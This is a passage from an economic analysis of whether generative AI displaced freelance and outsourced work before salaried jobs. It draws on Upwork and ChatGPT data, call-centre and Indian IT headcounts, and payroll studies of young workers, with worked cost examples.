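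Firms' own employees have probably taken over some of the work that freelancers did. OpenAI's *How AI is expanding what people do at work* (2026) analysed more than 800,000 messages from US ChatGPT users. Of the messages about tasks specific to an occupation, 43.5% concerned an occupation other than the user's own. In one example, a marketer fixes a website without waiting for a developer. If that developer was a freelancer, the work has moved inside the firm, but the developer could equally have been a colleague.

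### What clients still hire freelancers for

Stevens's data show how much clients pay platforms but not what they buy there. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, which researchers at OpenAI and Upwork published in November 2026, shows what kinds of work clients seek but not how much they pay. For 63 categories of work, the researchers divided each category's share of ChatGPT conversations in late 2025 by its share of Upwork posts in early 2023. A high ratio means that the category makes up a much larger share of ChatGPT use than it did of Upwork posts. They then checked whether each category's share of Upwork posts had risen or fallen by late 2025.

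In 43 of the 63 categories, the result fits substitution. Either people used ChatGPT a lot and the category lost share, as in content writing, or they used it little and the category gained share, as in video and animation. Of the other 20, 14 lost share despite low ChatGPT use and six gained share despite high use. About half of the categories would have fitted by chance, so the link between ChatGPT use and lost share is real but weak.

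Regression to the mean biases the data against this result but in favor of Stevens's. A category that happened to have unusually many posts in early 2023 gets a low ChatGPT ratio and then tends to lose share, which counts as a misfit. The 43 out of 63 figure may therefore understate the true link between ChatGPT use and lost share.

ChatGPT conversations are also a rough measure of what clients do with AI. The sample comes from individual consumer accounts and includes personal use, so a request for a wedding speech counts as writing even though the person would probably never have hired a writer. Web development's share of Upwork posts fell by almost two percentage points between early 2025 and early 2026, the largest fall of any category, but web development made up less than 0.5% of the conversations. Clients may be building websites with coding agents or website builders instead, which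 the OpenAI and Upwork researchers would not see.

A more serious limit for premise 3 is that shares don't measure total demand. Suppose a platform has 1,000 posts, 100 of them for video. If the total falls to 800 and video posts fall to 90, video's share rises from 10% to 11.25% even though there are ten fewer video jobs. Something like this may have happened on Upwork. According to the report, posts for content writing fell at more than twice the rate of all posts between early 2023 and early 2025, which implies that the total was falling too.

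Upwork's accounts provide some of the missing total. Clients spent $914 million on the platform in the third quarter of 2026 (Upwork, 2026). A year earlier, Upwork (2025) had 794,000 active clients, who had spent an average of $5,036 each over the previous 12 months, or about $1 billion a quarter. Client spending has fallen roughly 9% from that level. Quarterly revenue fell about 8% from a year earlier, from $201.7 million to $186 million.

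Spending on freelancers with AI skills, by contrast, rose by 55% to $112 million, about $40 million more than a year before. Spending on all other work fell by around $125 million compared with an average quarter in the year to September 2025, so growth in AI-related work made up for about a third of the fall. This is a rough estimate, and AI may not have caused the whole fall. Upwork's managers also mention a difficult market and a deliberate focus on "quality over quantity". But it is the most direct platform-wide evidence on premise 3, and it suggests that the premise is partly wrong, although AI-related work didn't grow enough to stop total spending from falling.

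Upwork describes the same quarter as a move towards "higher-value, more complex work and larger clients", and reports that spending per client reached a record $5,418. That average can rise because small clients leave, and Upwork's second-quarter results show that the number of active clients had already fallen by 4% in the year to June, to 763,000 (Upwork, 2026).

### Bigger projects, similar hourly pay

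The AI-related work is different from what clients used to buy. The projects are larger, but clients pay hardly any more per hour. The OpenAI and Upwork researchers class a job post as AI-related if it asks for AI skills, requires AI tools or involves improving AI output. Fixed-price budgets for these posts were about 52% higher than for other posts in the same category and month. On hourly contracts, the posted rate was 1.5% higher, and freelancers worked 41% more hours in the first 90 days.

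In June 2025, Axios reported Upwork data showing that freelancers in AI earned over 40% more per hour than others. That figure compares actual earnings across all kinds of work, so much of the gap may reflect machine-learning engineers charging more than data-entry clerks. It does not show that a copywriter who starts using AI would earn 40% more.

AI-related posts also more often combine tasks that clients rarely bought together before generative AI. On average, 8.4% of the task pairs in an AI-related post had appeared in fewer than 200 posts before generative AI, compared with 2.4% in other posts. Most pairs in AI-related posts were therefore already common. Typical new combinations include AI-generated video with editing and motion graphics, or building a chatbot and integrating it into an app.

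The researchers compared posts and didn't follow individual clients, so the larger budgets don't show that clients who stopped buying one kind of work started buying another. The café owner may have stopped buying website text while a software company that had never hired a writer commissioned a chatbot. Freelancers as a group would then get some of the money back, but it would come from different clients and go mostly to different freelancers. The report calls these comparisons descriptive and claims no causal effect. OpenAI, like Upwork, also benefits from the idea that people will keep hiring freelancers to work with AI. Upwork's earlier report, *AI Trends on the World's Work Marketplace*, had described AI substitution as "limited and transitional".

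### Could AI make firms buy more outside work?

Coase's theory also gives a reason to doubt premise 3. If AI makes it cheaper to find, brief and check outsiders, firms should buy more outside work.

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues develop this argument for AI agents in *The Coasean Singularity?*, since agents could do most of that work very cheaply. They expect agents to catch on early in markets with huge numbers of possible partners, such as freelance hiring, because an agent can assess thousands of candidates rather than the handful a person looks at. Lower costs would also make more projects worth starting.

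Cheaper hiring could also change which outsiders get the work. *Going Headless?* (2026) argues that customers have tended to buy ready-made bundles of AI software because combining parts from separate suppliers was too much trouble, and that agents remove much of that trouble. By the same logic, a company that used to hire an agency to build a whole website might instead have an AI agent divide the job among a freelance designer, writer and programmer. *The Headless Firm* adds that knowledge now goes out of date faster, which makes it expensive to keep a wide range of skills in-house. A company that makes two videos a year may prefer to hire an outsider who keeps up with the tools.

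Upwork is already trying to lower these costs. In August 2026 it launched a connection that lets AI agents, and clients using ChatGPT or Claude, draft job posts and search for freelancers. Spending on work that started this way more than doubled between September and October, though probably from a very small base, since the service was only two months old.

Agents can also make hiring harder. Shahidi and colleagues warn that if AI makes applying almost effortless, employers may receive so many applications that choosing between them takes more work than before. A well-written proposal used to show that a freelancer had read the brief and could write. If 200 freelancers each have an agent write one, the client either needs another way to tell them apart, perhaps a paid trial, or goes back to someone she already knows.

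AI may also favor larger firms. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) points out that a firm can use the data its AI agents generate as they work to improve them, then copy the improvement to all its other agents at once. Costs fall as the firm does more, which gives it a reason to keep work in-house.

*Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) argues that cheaper markets favour buying work from outside over doing it in-house, but that somebody still has to defend the result if it goes wrong. The need for someone to take responsibility could favour either option. A company may keep a task in-house because it will get the blame anyway, or pay an outside lawyer because the lawyer will answer for the advice.

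### Has legal work moved in-house?

The best data on whether AI has led firms to stop buying professional services and do the work themselves come from American law, where companies have long divided work between their own lawyers and outside firms. Zhang and colleagues used census data to measure the share of lawyers employed in the private sector who work outside the legal industry, mostly for client companies. That share rose from 22.8% in 2010 to 28.7% in 2019, and was 29.0% by 2024. Nearly all of the move in-house therefore happened before generative AI, and industries that adopted AI faster didn't add in-house lawyers any faster.

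But headcount is a poor measure of where work is done. An in-house lawyer who drafts contracts twice as fast with AI can take over work from an outside firm without new colleagues, just as the coffee-machine company's staff translators could take over ten manuals from freelancers. Outside firms' revenue is a better measure. In 2025, law firms' income from business customers, adjusted for prices, was 5.5% above its pre-pandemic trend. A large shift of legal work in-house is therefore unlikely, though income might have grown even faster without AI.

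Clients appear to have moved work between outside suppliers. Revenue at the 100 largest US law firms grew by 13% in 2025, but a sample of 50 of them billed only 0.1% more hours. Midsize firms billed about 5% more hours in the second half of the year. The most expensive firms charge over $1,000 an hour and others roughly $600, so clients have good reason to send routine matters to the cheaper ones, as they were already doing before generative AI.

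In a model by Zhang and colleagues, AI speeds this up and also raises prices at the top. Suppose some of an expensive firm's clients allow it to use AI and compare prices carefully, while others don't allow AI because the stakes are too high. As cheaper firms get better with AI, the price-conscious clients leave. The rest care less about price, so the expensive firm can charge more while doing less work. Something similar might happen to freelancers. The few translators who still get work on contracts or safety warnings could raise their rates even as most of their colleagues lose clients. Average rates would then be a misleading sign of how the occupation was doing.

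Individuals have done more of their own legal work. In the three years to September 2025, the number of ordinary federal civil cases in which someone represented themselves grew by 86%. Cases in which everyone had a lawyer also grew by 21%, and household spending on legal services rose further above its earlier trend. Many of the people who now draft their own complaints might otherwise not have sued. Similarly, a café owner who uses ChatGPT to write a weekly newsletter she would never have paid for takes no work from a freelancer.

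Legal work is hard for AI, so findings about it may not apply to work such as writing product descriptions. In October 2026, the best AI system fully completed only about a quarter of the tasks in one test of legal work, and a company that gets a contract wrong can lose far more than the lawyer's fee. Zhang and colleagues work for micro1, which produces some of the legal AI tests they cite, but their employment and revenue figures don't depend on those tests.

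### When each effect wins

A firm can hire a freelancer for a job or have its own staff do it with AI. Hiring a freelancer costs her fee plus the expense of finding her, briefing her and checking her work. The firm picks the cheaper option, or neither if both cost more than the job is worth.

The table gives three invented examples for the coffee-machine company, whose staff cost $40 an hour.

| Job | Worth to the company | Hiring before AI | Hiring with AI | Own staff with AI | Result |
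|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating a manual | $1,500 | $800 | $380 | $210 | Moves in-house |
| Animation for a trade fair | $2,000 | $2,200 | $1,700 | $2,400 | Company hires for the first time |
| Translating safety warnings | $3,000 | $1,200 | $980 | $1,210 | Stays with the freelancer |

AI cuts the cost of hiring a freelancer to translate the manual by more than half, because the freelancer works faster and the company spends less time on the brief. But an employee can now produce the translation in five hours with $10 worth of AI, for a total of $210. That is less than the freelancer's fee, so doing the work in-house would save money even if finding and briefing her cost nothing. And if the company has an AI model write a good brief, it can give that brief to the model instead of to her.

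The theory of cheaper markets applies to jobs like the animation. The company used to go without one, because a freelancer would have charged $1,800 and finding and managing her would have cost another $400. With AI, her fee drops to $1,600 and the cost of finding and managing her drops to $100, so the animation is now worth buying. The staff could attempt it themselves, but it would take them 60 hours.

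The safety warnings take an employee as little time as the manual, but a mistake in them could force a $100,000 recall. If the risk of a recall is 1% with the employee and 0.1% with a freelance specialist, the company should add $1,000 to the cost of using its own staff and $100 to the cost of hiring the freelancer. The freelancer keeps the work because she is less likely to make a mistake.

On these assumptions, AI leads companies to buy fewer small, low-risk jobs that staff can now do, and more work that used to be too much trouble to arrange and that AI can't yet do well. The first group matches what disappeared from the platforms, and the second resembles the larger projects on Upwork. But the boundary moves as models improve. If a better model cuts the staff's time on the animation from 60 hours to 40, doing it in-house costs $1,600, and the company stops hiring a freelancer for it.

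## Call centres, back offices and IT services: evidence on outsourcing

*The GenAI Divide*, an MIT report from July 2025, is the usual source for the claim that firms use AI to replace outsourced work before their own staff. Challapally and colleagues wrote that the companies doing best with AI were saving $2 million to $10 million a year by ending business process outsourcing (BPO) contracts for customer service and document processing. These companies also spent 30% less on outside agencies for creative work and content, and financial firms saved $1 million a year on outsourced risk checks. The companies did this without cutting many of their own jobs.

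Such sums are small for the outsourcing industry. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), an opinion piece by the economist J.C. Punongbayan, puts the Philippine industry's 2025 revenue at $40 billion and its workforce at about 1.9 million, or roughly $21,000 in revenue per worker. At that rate, $2 million to $10 million pays for 95 to 475 workers. A thousand clients would each have to save $5 million to remove an eighth of the Philippine industry's revenue.

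The evidence for the savings is also thin. Challapally and colleagues drew on 52 interviews, a survey of 153 leaders and a review of more than 300 publicly announced AI projects, but they name no companies and don't say how many made each saving. The 5% of organisations with a task-specific AI system in successful use would be two or three of the 52. The study also has no comparison group, so some of the contracts might have ended anyway.

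Axios' *AI is already displacing these jobs* adds that one company in the study saved $8 million a year by spending $8,000 on an AI tool. At Philippine rates, $8 million pays for a year's work by about 380 people. The $8,000 is very unlikely to include the cost of connecting the tool to the company's systems and checking its work.

The MIT researchers are inconsistent about cuts to companies' own staff. They report no material reduction in one passage, but in another they say that internal headcount fell slightly and that AI-related cuts affected 5% to 20% of customer support and administrative processing, though it isn't clear how many of the people affected were employees. Challapally told Axios that there didn't seem to be any layoffs. The interviews may have missed some internal cuts, because executives were reluctant to discuss the subject and it is easier to admit to cancelling a supplier's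 contract than to dismissing staff.

Project NANDA also develops infrastructure for AI agents, a technology the report recommends. According to the report, companies would save on outside work rather than reorganise, but only until AI systems could operate autonomously. Agents have improved a great deal since July 2025. At best, the report shows that a few companies behaved as premise 2 predicts. If many others had done the same, outsourcing companies should by now be losing work.

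### Call-centre jobs in rich and poor countries

Call-centre employment is falling worldwide. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the workforce data company Revelio Labs, reports that employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Of 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the last eight show headcount lower than a year earlier, and the latest of these falls was the steepest.

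The call-centre peak came 13 months after ChatGPT's release. By then, freelance writing posts had already dropped by about 30% relative to less exposed work in the data that Demirci and colleagues analysed. The effect on call centres, if AI caused it, was later and much smaller. This is consistent with contracts and procurement departments slowing adoption, but another possible explanation is that chatbots could write a blog post well before they could resolve a disputed bill over the phone.

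Revelio compared call-centre jobs with other office and administrative jobs in middle-income countries. The two used to grow in line with each other, but after ChatGPT's release call-centre jobs stalled or declined while the rest of white-collar work kept growing. A general slowdown would not easily explain that difference, though causes other than AI are possible.

The decline began in high-income countries. The number of customer service representatives in the United States fell 3.7%, from 2,859,000 in 2023 to 2,753,000, according to official figures cited in Contact Center Pipeline (2026), a trade magazine. Some of those jobs may have moved abroad, but that wouldn't change the worldwide total. Offshoring alone therefore can't explain Revelio's figure unless the company's data cover the new jobs less completely than the old ones.

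The Philippine contact-centre and business-process segment added roughly 60,000 workers in 2025, an increase of 3.7%, to reach 1.68 million, according to industry association figures reported by The Straits Times. This doesn't contradict Revelio, because employment can grow in one country while the world total shrinks. The segment also includes back-office work such as accounting, which may be growing faster than phone support. The association also has an interest in reassuring clients and recruits.

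The association originally aimed for 2.5 million workers across the whole industry by 2028, which Punongbayan calculates would have required growth of about 9.6% a year. Its best case is now 2.14 million, or about 4% a year. He thinks the change partly corrects an overambitious target. Another reason for caution is that the US Congress is considering a bill to discourage companies from sending call-centre work abroad, and clients may postpone expansion before any law passes. About 75% of the industry's clients are in the US, according to Manila Bulletin's *AI threatens call center jobs despite Philippines' global success* (2025).

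The same article cites a World Bank finding that two-thirds of Philippine companies exporting digital services were actively implementing AI, but only a quarter had seen the structure of their jobs change. AI may still have limited hiring even though employment grew. Punongbayan mentions research in which AI assistance helped support staff resolve 15% more problems an hour. If every agent in the segment had become 15% more productive in 2025, the work would have had to grow by about 19% for employment to rise by 3.7%. Most agents probably gained less than that, but some of the industry's growth in output may have needed no new staff.

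Premise 2 should also matter less than usual in call centres. Contact Center Pipeline estimates that 30% to 45% of American call-centre staff leave each year. A department that replaced none of them would halve in 14 months to two years, compared with nine to ten years at the 7% departure rate used earlier. A bank can therefore shrink its own call centre almost as fast as it could run down an outsourcing contract, without paying severance.

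### Indian IT services

Indian IT services companies maintain software, test programs and run technical help desks for clients around the world. Much of this work is routine, and current AI models are good at code, so these companies should be among the outsourcing suppliers most exposed to AI. Yet the five largest added 16,055 employees between April and September 2026, up from 3,097 in the same months of 2025, according to Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026). They employ more than a million people, so their workforce grew by less than 2%.

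The table's headcounts come from company results reported in Prokerala's *TCS Q2 net profit jumps 4 pc to Rs 13,884 crore* (2026), EconoTimes' *Infosys Adds 4,480 Employees as IT Services Attrition Falls to 12.7%* (2026) and Free Press Journal's *HCLTech Adds 6,450 Employees In September Quarter* (2026). The revenue growth figures come from EconoTimes' *HCLTech Leads Four Major Indian IT Firms in Q2 Revenue Growth* (2026) and exclude currency movements.

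| Company | Staff on 30 September 2026 | Change in staff over the quarter | Revenue growth over the quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tata Consultancy Services (TCS) | 598,056 | +0.7% | +0.5% |
| Infosys | 332,542 | +1.4% | +1.2% |
| HCLTech | 230,339 | +2.9% | +2.3% |

At all three companies, staff grew slightly faster than revenue. If AI were letting them do the same work with far fewer people, one would expect revenue to grow faster than staff, unless prices were falling just as fast. A single quarter can mislead, because companies hire many graduates at this time of year, and TCS said it was keeping more staff in reserve for future projects. But at Wipro, another of the five, revenue was flat and headcount fell sharply.

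Headcount hardly grew over a full year. Infosys had 551 more employees than in September 2025. TCS had 593,314 a year earlier, according to Investywise's *Tata Consultancy Services Q2 FY26 Earnings Call Transcript*, and has grown by 0.8% since. About 13% of TCS's IT staff leave each year, which would be nearly 80,000 people if that rate applies to the whole company. TCS could have shrunk quickly by not replacing them, but slightly more people joined over the year than left.

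Business Standard reports that TCS laid off nearly 20,000 people in 2025, which was unprecedented for the company. It is unclear how much of this was due to AI. The company put severance costs for a single quarter at ₹1,135 crore (about $130 million), none of which its clients paid directly.

The kinds of staff these companies want are also changing, which the totals don't show. Neeti Sharma, who runs the staffing company TeamLease Digital, told Business Standard that companies were dismissing more people than they were replacing in software maintenance, manual testing and basic technical support, especially those with five to twelve years' experience. Hiring in fields such as AI and cybersecurity was growing by about 16% a year, while IT hiring overall had declined by 3%. Recent graduates filled 60% to 65% of the net new positions at the top five companies.

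TCS has also been hiring more subcontractors, partly because tougher visa rules have made it harder to send its own staff to the US. Its finance chief said the company needed them to meet short-term demand for skills. So a company that sells outsourced work is itself buying more outside labour, as Bertola's theory would predict for a firm unsure of future demand.

### When revenue falls but the work doesn't

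TP, formerly Teleperformance, is one of the world's largest call-centre companies. ABC Bourse's *TP ajuste son objectif de chiffre d’affaires 2026* (2026) reports that TP's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was €2,532 million, down 1.2% on a comparable basis, and that the company lowered its revenue target for the year. The decline was concentrated in "Trust & Safety", which mostly means checking social media posts against a platform's rules. Excluding that business, TP's revenue would have grown by 2.0%.

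In TP's core business, which excludes specialised services such as interpreting and visa processing, revenue fell by 1.0% overall but rose by 2.9% without Trust & Safety. Trust & Safety revenue must therefore have shrunk by about 17% if it made up a fifth of core revenue a year earlier, or by about 36% if it made up a tenth. In its first-quarter results, TP (2026) referred to a continuing trend towards automation in this work. Moderators apply a long written rulebook to one post at a time, so their work is a good example of premise 1. Some platforms may also have chosen to moderate less.

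TP also attributes its falling revenue to clients moving work to cheaper countries faster than before. Suppose TP charges $30 an hour for an agent in Ohio and $12 for one in Manila. If a client moves 100 agents' work from Ohio to Manila, TP's revenue from that work falls by 60%, even though 100 people still answer the phones. An investor looking only at revenue might conclude that AI had replaced most of the agents.

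TP's back-office work grew at a double-digit rate and its customer service business grew slightly, which is evidence against a general collapse in demand for outsourcing.

If clients are waiting for their contracts to end before they switch to AI, the effect should show up in new bookings before revenue. Accenture, which runs business functions for clients as well as advising them, increased its revenue by 5.6% to $18.7 billion in its third fiscal quarter of 2026. But Jain and Khandelwal (2026), in *Accenture postQ*, note that new bookings were weaker than expected, particularly in managed services, the part of the business closest to BPO. This may be an early sign of that switch, though one disappointing quarter could have many causes.

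### Who keeps the saving?

A freelance translator who works faster with AI can take on more clients or work fewer hours. When an outsourcing company introduces AI, the result depends on what the client pays for under the contract.

Suppose the coffee-machine company pays a supplier $400,000 a year for 20 customer service agents, and AI would let 12 agents do the same work. If the company pays per agent, its bill drops to $240,000. The supplier loses $160,000 in revenue, so it has little reason to introduce AI until a rival offers to. If the company pays per resolved complaint, it still pays $400,000 and the supplier keeps the saving, at least until the contract comes up for renewal. Eight agents are no longer needed in either case, but a researcher with the company's payment records would see a 40% cut in the first case and no change in the second.

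Suppliers' public claims about these savings vary widely. According to Revelio Labs, the chief executive of TaskUs, an outsourcing company that sells the service, has forecast that AI agents could cut customer support costs by 25% to 50%. TP's programme of AI and other cost reductions aims to save €150 million to €170 million a year, less than 2% of its revenue, and investors can check whether it meets that target.

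Some evidence suggests that clients of Indian IT companies are getting much of the benefit of AI. Business Standard's *India's IT companies likely to see sombre H1 FY27 as weakness persists* (2026) lists AI-related pressure on prices among the reasons for weak demand. Suppliers have still protected their profit margins. *India's IT firms hold margins as AI gains offset cost pressures* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) reports that TCS kept 24% of its revenue as operating profit in the September quarter and Infosys kept 21%.

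A supplier's margin can stay steady even when its client gets all the savings from AI. Suppose a supplier charges $100 for a job that costs it $76, a margin of 24%. AI then cuts its costs by a quarter, to $57. If the price falls to $75, the margin is still 24%, but profit has dropped from $24 to $18. The client saves $25, more than the $19 cut in the supplier's costs. To keep the same profit per job, the supplier would have to raise its margin to nearly 30%. Real margins also depend on wages and exchange rates, so this example doesn't prove who gained, but it is a reason to interpret the 24% cautiously.

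### Why cheap labour is harder to replace

The wage gap between countries may matter more for outsourcing than the cost of ending a contract. Suppose an agent answers 10,000 calls a year, at a total cost to the employer or supplier of $40,000 in a rich country or $8,000 abroad. Setting up an AI system to take over the agent's share of the calls costs $6,000. The table shows what happens at different running costs.

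| Yearly cost of running the AI | Saving on the $40,000 agent | Time to recover set-up cost | Saving on the $8,000 agent | Time to recover set-up cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $20,000 a year | 4 months | Loss of $12,000 a year | Never |
| $10,000 | $30,000 a year | 2 months | Loss of $2,000 a year | Never |
| $5,000 | $35,000 a year | 2 months | $3,000 a year | 2 years |
| $1,000 | $39,000 a year | 2 months | $7,000 a year | 10 months |

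At $10,000 a year, the AI saves $30,000 on the agent in the rich country, but moving her job abroad would save $32,000. Leaving aside the cost of the move, AI saves more than offshoring only when it costs less than $8,000 a year to run. Until then, firms under pressure to cut costs have a reason to offshore more. This would explain why call-centre jobs declined first in rich countries, why TP's clients are moving work offshore faster, and why the Philippine industry is still growing.

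Lower wages abroad also weaken the claim that outsourced work is lost first. An American bank may find it easier to cut an order with a supplier in Manila than to dismiss its own agents in Ohio, as premise 2 suggests. But if the agents in Ohio cost five times as much, the bank could pay severance and still save more by replacing them with AI. Low rates similarly protect freelancers in poor countries, such as the translator in Nairobi in the earlier example.

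How long this protection lasts depends on the price of AI. An undated post on the forum LessWrong, *Where will call center workers go*, estimates that a human agent costs $2 to $10 per call and that AI will cost pennies. At ten cents a call, the AI in the example costs $1,000 a year (last row of the table). The agent abroad costs 80 cents a call, so replacing her pays for itself in ten months, and cheap labour would then only delay automation.

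Those pennies don't cover calls that the AI gets wrong. The post attributes the slow progress to technology that wasn't good enough yet and customers' strong preference for people. If the AI can finish only half of the agent's calls and still costs $1,000 a year, it saves $19,000 in the rich country and $3,000 abroad. A few angry customers could easily cost the client $3,000.

### What happened at particular companies

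Duolingo, which makes a language-learning app, is perhaps the best-known example of a company that treated contractors and employees differently. Around the end of 2023 it cut about a tenth of its contractors and said that AI was part of the reason. In April 2025 its chief executive, Luis von Ahn, told staff in a memo that the company would gradually stop using contractors for work that AI could handle, and that teams would get new positions only if they couldn't automate more of their work. Contractors therefore lost work they already had, while the limit on new positions affected prospective employees more than current ones, an effect that would not appear in layoff counts.

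The Swedish payments company Klarna announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time customer service agents. This figure measured the amount of work, not the number of dismissals. Klarna bought most of its customer service from outsourcing companies, which could move agents to other clients. Value the Markets' *AI shakes up the call center industry* nevertheless describes the change as replacing a 700-person department, with mixed results.

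In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that focusing too much on cost had lowered quality. The company kept its AI assistant but began recruiting remote customer service workers with flexible hours, so that any customer who wanted a human could reach one. Klarna's experience supports the claim that companies can try AI on outsourced work first, and it also shows how easily they can return to human labour afterwards.

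In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs among its own employees because of a new voice bot. The employees' union challenged the decision before Australia's labour tribunal and said that calls were increasing. In August the bank apologised and withdrew the cuts. If the bank had made the same mistake with an outsourcing company's agents, it could have quietly ordered more of them the following month.

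Companies that want human agents back may also turn to outsourcing. DMG Consulting's *Will AI help or hurt contact center BPOs* reports that some firms that had cut call-centre staff in anticipation of automation were rehiring, and argues that BPO companies are well placed to fill such gaps quickly. It cites a Gartner survey from December 2025 in which only 20% of customer service leaders had reduced headcount because of AI. DMG advises the call-centre industry, but its argument follows from premise 2, because a company that regrets a recent round of layoffs may outsource the work rather than hire people and risk another round.

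Best Buy, the American electronics chain, is also moving in-house work to an outside supplier. On 1 October 2026 TCS announced that it would take over Best Buy's captive (company-owned) office in India. TCS's chief executive described the deal as part of a new kind of partnership for using AI at scale, according to Prokerala. Best Buy's salaried employees there will become outsourced workers. If AI later eliminates some of their jobs, the loss will count as a decline in outsourcing, whereas before the transfer it would have counted as Best Buy cutting its own staff.

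All of these companies made the news, so they can't show how common each pattern is.

### Could AI bring the work home?

Whether AI reduces offshoring in the long run may depend on what kind of work it does best. IESE's *Will AI upend the offshoring of global knowledge work?* (2026) summarises a theory by economists Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamas, which starts from a world where rich countries specialise in solving difficult problems and poorer countries in routine office work. Most of the data centres that run AI are in rich countries, especially the US.

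Suppose first that AI is about as capable as a routine worker. Companies in poorer countries can then use it for routine work and move their most knowledgeable people to harder problems. A call-centre company in Manila might let AI answer questions about delivery dates and promote its best agents to handle fraud cases or broken machines. The country would specialise less in routine work and could even start selling problem-solving to richer countries, which would reverse the pattern of the past few decades.

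If AI instead matches highly skilled workers, the old pattern gets stronger. Rich countries gain many more problem-solvers, both human and artificial, who need people to do the routine work around them. An AI system that diagnoses faults in coffee machines might create work for agents in Manila who calm the customer down, find the serial number and arrange the repair. More capable AI therefore creates more demand for offshore routine work than less capable AI does.

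The second case seems to require AI to remain fairly expensive to run. An AI that can diagnose a rare fault can probably also ask for a serial number, so a company would give that simpler task to a person only if the person cost less than the AI. If the AI could handle a year's worth of calls for $1,000, even the $8,000 agent would be too expensive. Ide and Talamas also stress that once AI can complete long tasks without supervision, it may replace the least knowledgeable workers, while the most knowledgeable gain by directing it.

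AI could also increase offshoring by removing language barriers. Fortune reports that an early AI translation feature for eBay listings raised international exports by 17.5%, and the economist Emma Harrington told the magazine that something similar may now be happening with labour. A German company that used to need German-speaking agents in Leipzig could hire people in Manila or Nairobi and have AI translate both sides of the conversation. AI would then cause the agents in Leipzig to lose their jobs to workers abroad.

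## Were salaried workers affected later, or only more slowly?

Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, freelance job posts for writing, software and engineering had fallen by about a fifth relative to other work. Company payrolls showed no such drop. But payrolls change slowly even when firms change their plans quickly, so this difference doesn't prove that AI affected freelancers first.

### How turnover can produce "freelancers first"

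Almost all demand on a freelance platform comes from new job posts. If clients want 20% fewer writing jobs done, they post 20% fewer, and a chart of posts shows the full drop that week.

A firm with 1,000 employees, of whom 20% leave each year, normally hires 200 people a year to replace them. Suppose it cuts its hiring by 20%, to 160 a year, and dismisses nobody. It has 960 employees after one year and 928 after two. After *t* years it has

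*N*(*t*) = 800 + 200 × 0.8*ᵗ*.

Headcount falls towards 800, where 160 people leave and 160 arrive each year. The final fall is 20%, the same as on the platform, but the firm takes about three years to get halfway there. A researcher who compared the two after one year would find a 20% fall for freelancers and a 4% fall for employees, even though the clients and the employer had reacted on the same day.

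The firm's hiring drops by 20% immediately, so new hires are a better comparison for platform posts than total staff, though still an imperfect one. A firm that needs only 4% fewer people can also cut its hiring from 200 to 160 for one year, then hire 192 a year to stay at 960. In the first year, its hiring and headcount are the same as those of the firm that is heading for 800. A fall in hiring therefore has to last before it shows that a firm needs much less labour.

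### Why the published figures can't be ranked

Researchers have measured job posts, contracts, earnings and employment, and the same event affects each differently. Suppose clients post 20% fewer translation jobs and employers hire 20% fewer translators, starting on the same day. The table shows what researchers would find a year later.

| What they measure | Change after one year |
|---|---|
| New job posts on a platform | −20% |
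| Jobs per freelancer, if a tenth of the freelancers have left | −11% |
| Freelancers' earnings, if half come from older contracts that are still running | −10% |
| New hires of salaried translators | −20% |
| Salaried translators on the payroll, if a fifth leave each year | −4% |

The real figures are just as hard to compare. Brookings reports 2% fewer contracts and 5% lower earnings for exposed freelancers, other teams found over 20% fewer posts, and the best-known payroll study finds a 19% gap for some young employees. That gap is more than nine times the drop in contracts but slightly smaller than the drop in posts, so which group seems to have suffered more depends on the freelance figure used.

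### Young employees in exposed occupations

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. The main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month. The researchers sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure.

The study found no sign of widespread job losses. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment at these firms grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed group of occupations.

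Employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in those two groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

Firms produced this gap by hiring fewer young people. Since 2022, young workers have become less likely to leave their jobs, and this is at least as true in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed.

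The best evidence that AI is involved comes from data on how people use Anthropic's Claude models. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where users tend to hand whole tasks to the AI. No similar decline appeared in occupations where people mainly use it to help with their own work.

### Applying the turnover example to the payroll data

A cut in hiring reduces the number of 22- to 25-year-olds at a firm much faster than it reduces total headcount, because a quarter of them turn 26 each year. If a fifth of the rest leave their jobs, the group loses 40% of its members annually. A 20% cut in hiring would then shrink the group by 8% in one year and 13% in two.

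At that rate of turnover, a fall of about 23% in relative hiring, starting when ChatGPT came out, would produce the 19% gap by June 2026. This rough estimate suggests that firms cut their hiring of young people for exposed jobs by about as much as clients cut their freelance posts, which fell by 21% to 24%. Much of the apparent delay could then come from the time lower hiring takes to reduce payrolls.

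There may also have been some real delay. An immediate 23% fall in hiring would have produced a gap of about 17% by July 2025, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured 15%, so the fall in hiring probably started smaller and grew.

Slow turnover can't explain the results for experienced employees. If firms had cut hiring by 20% at every age in exposed occupations, and a fifth of experienced staff left each year, those occupations would now have about 11% fewer experienced staff than without the cut. Instead, employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%, similar to the growth in less exposed work.

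Hui and colleagues, by contrast, found that a strong record gave freelancers on Upwork no protection. This difference is some of the better evidence that the type of contract matters, although experience may mean something different in the two settings. An experienced employee often supervises others and knows the firm, while an experienced freelancer may have written 500 product descriptions for 300 clients.

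### Explanations that don't involve AI

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and don't claim that AI caused the whole gap. Differences in education, for example, may explain part of it. In their longer-running sample, which goes back to 2018, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the difference to 9 points. If the pandemic left graduates less well prepared, the smaller number is closer to AI's effect. But if AI is best at what people learn at university, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

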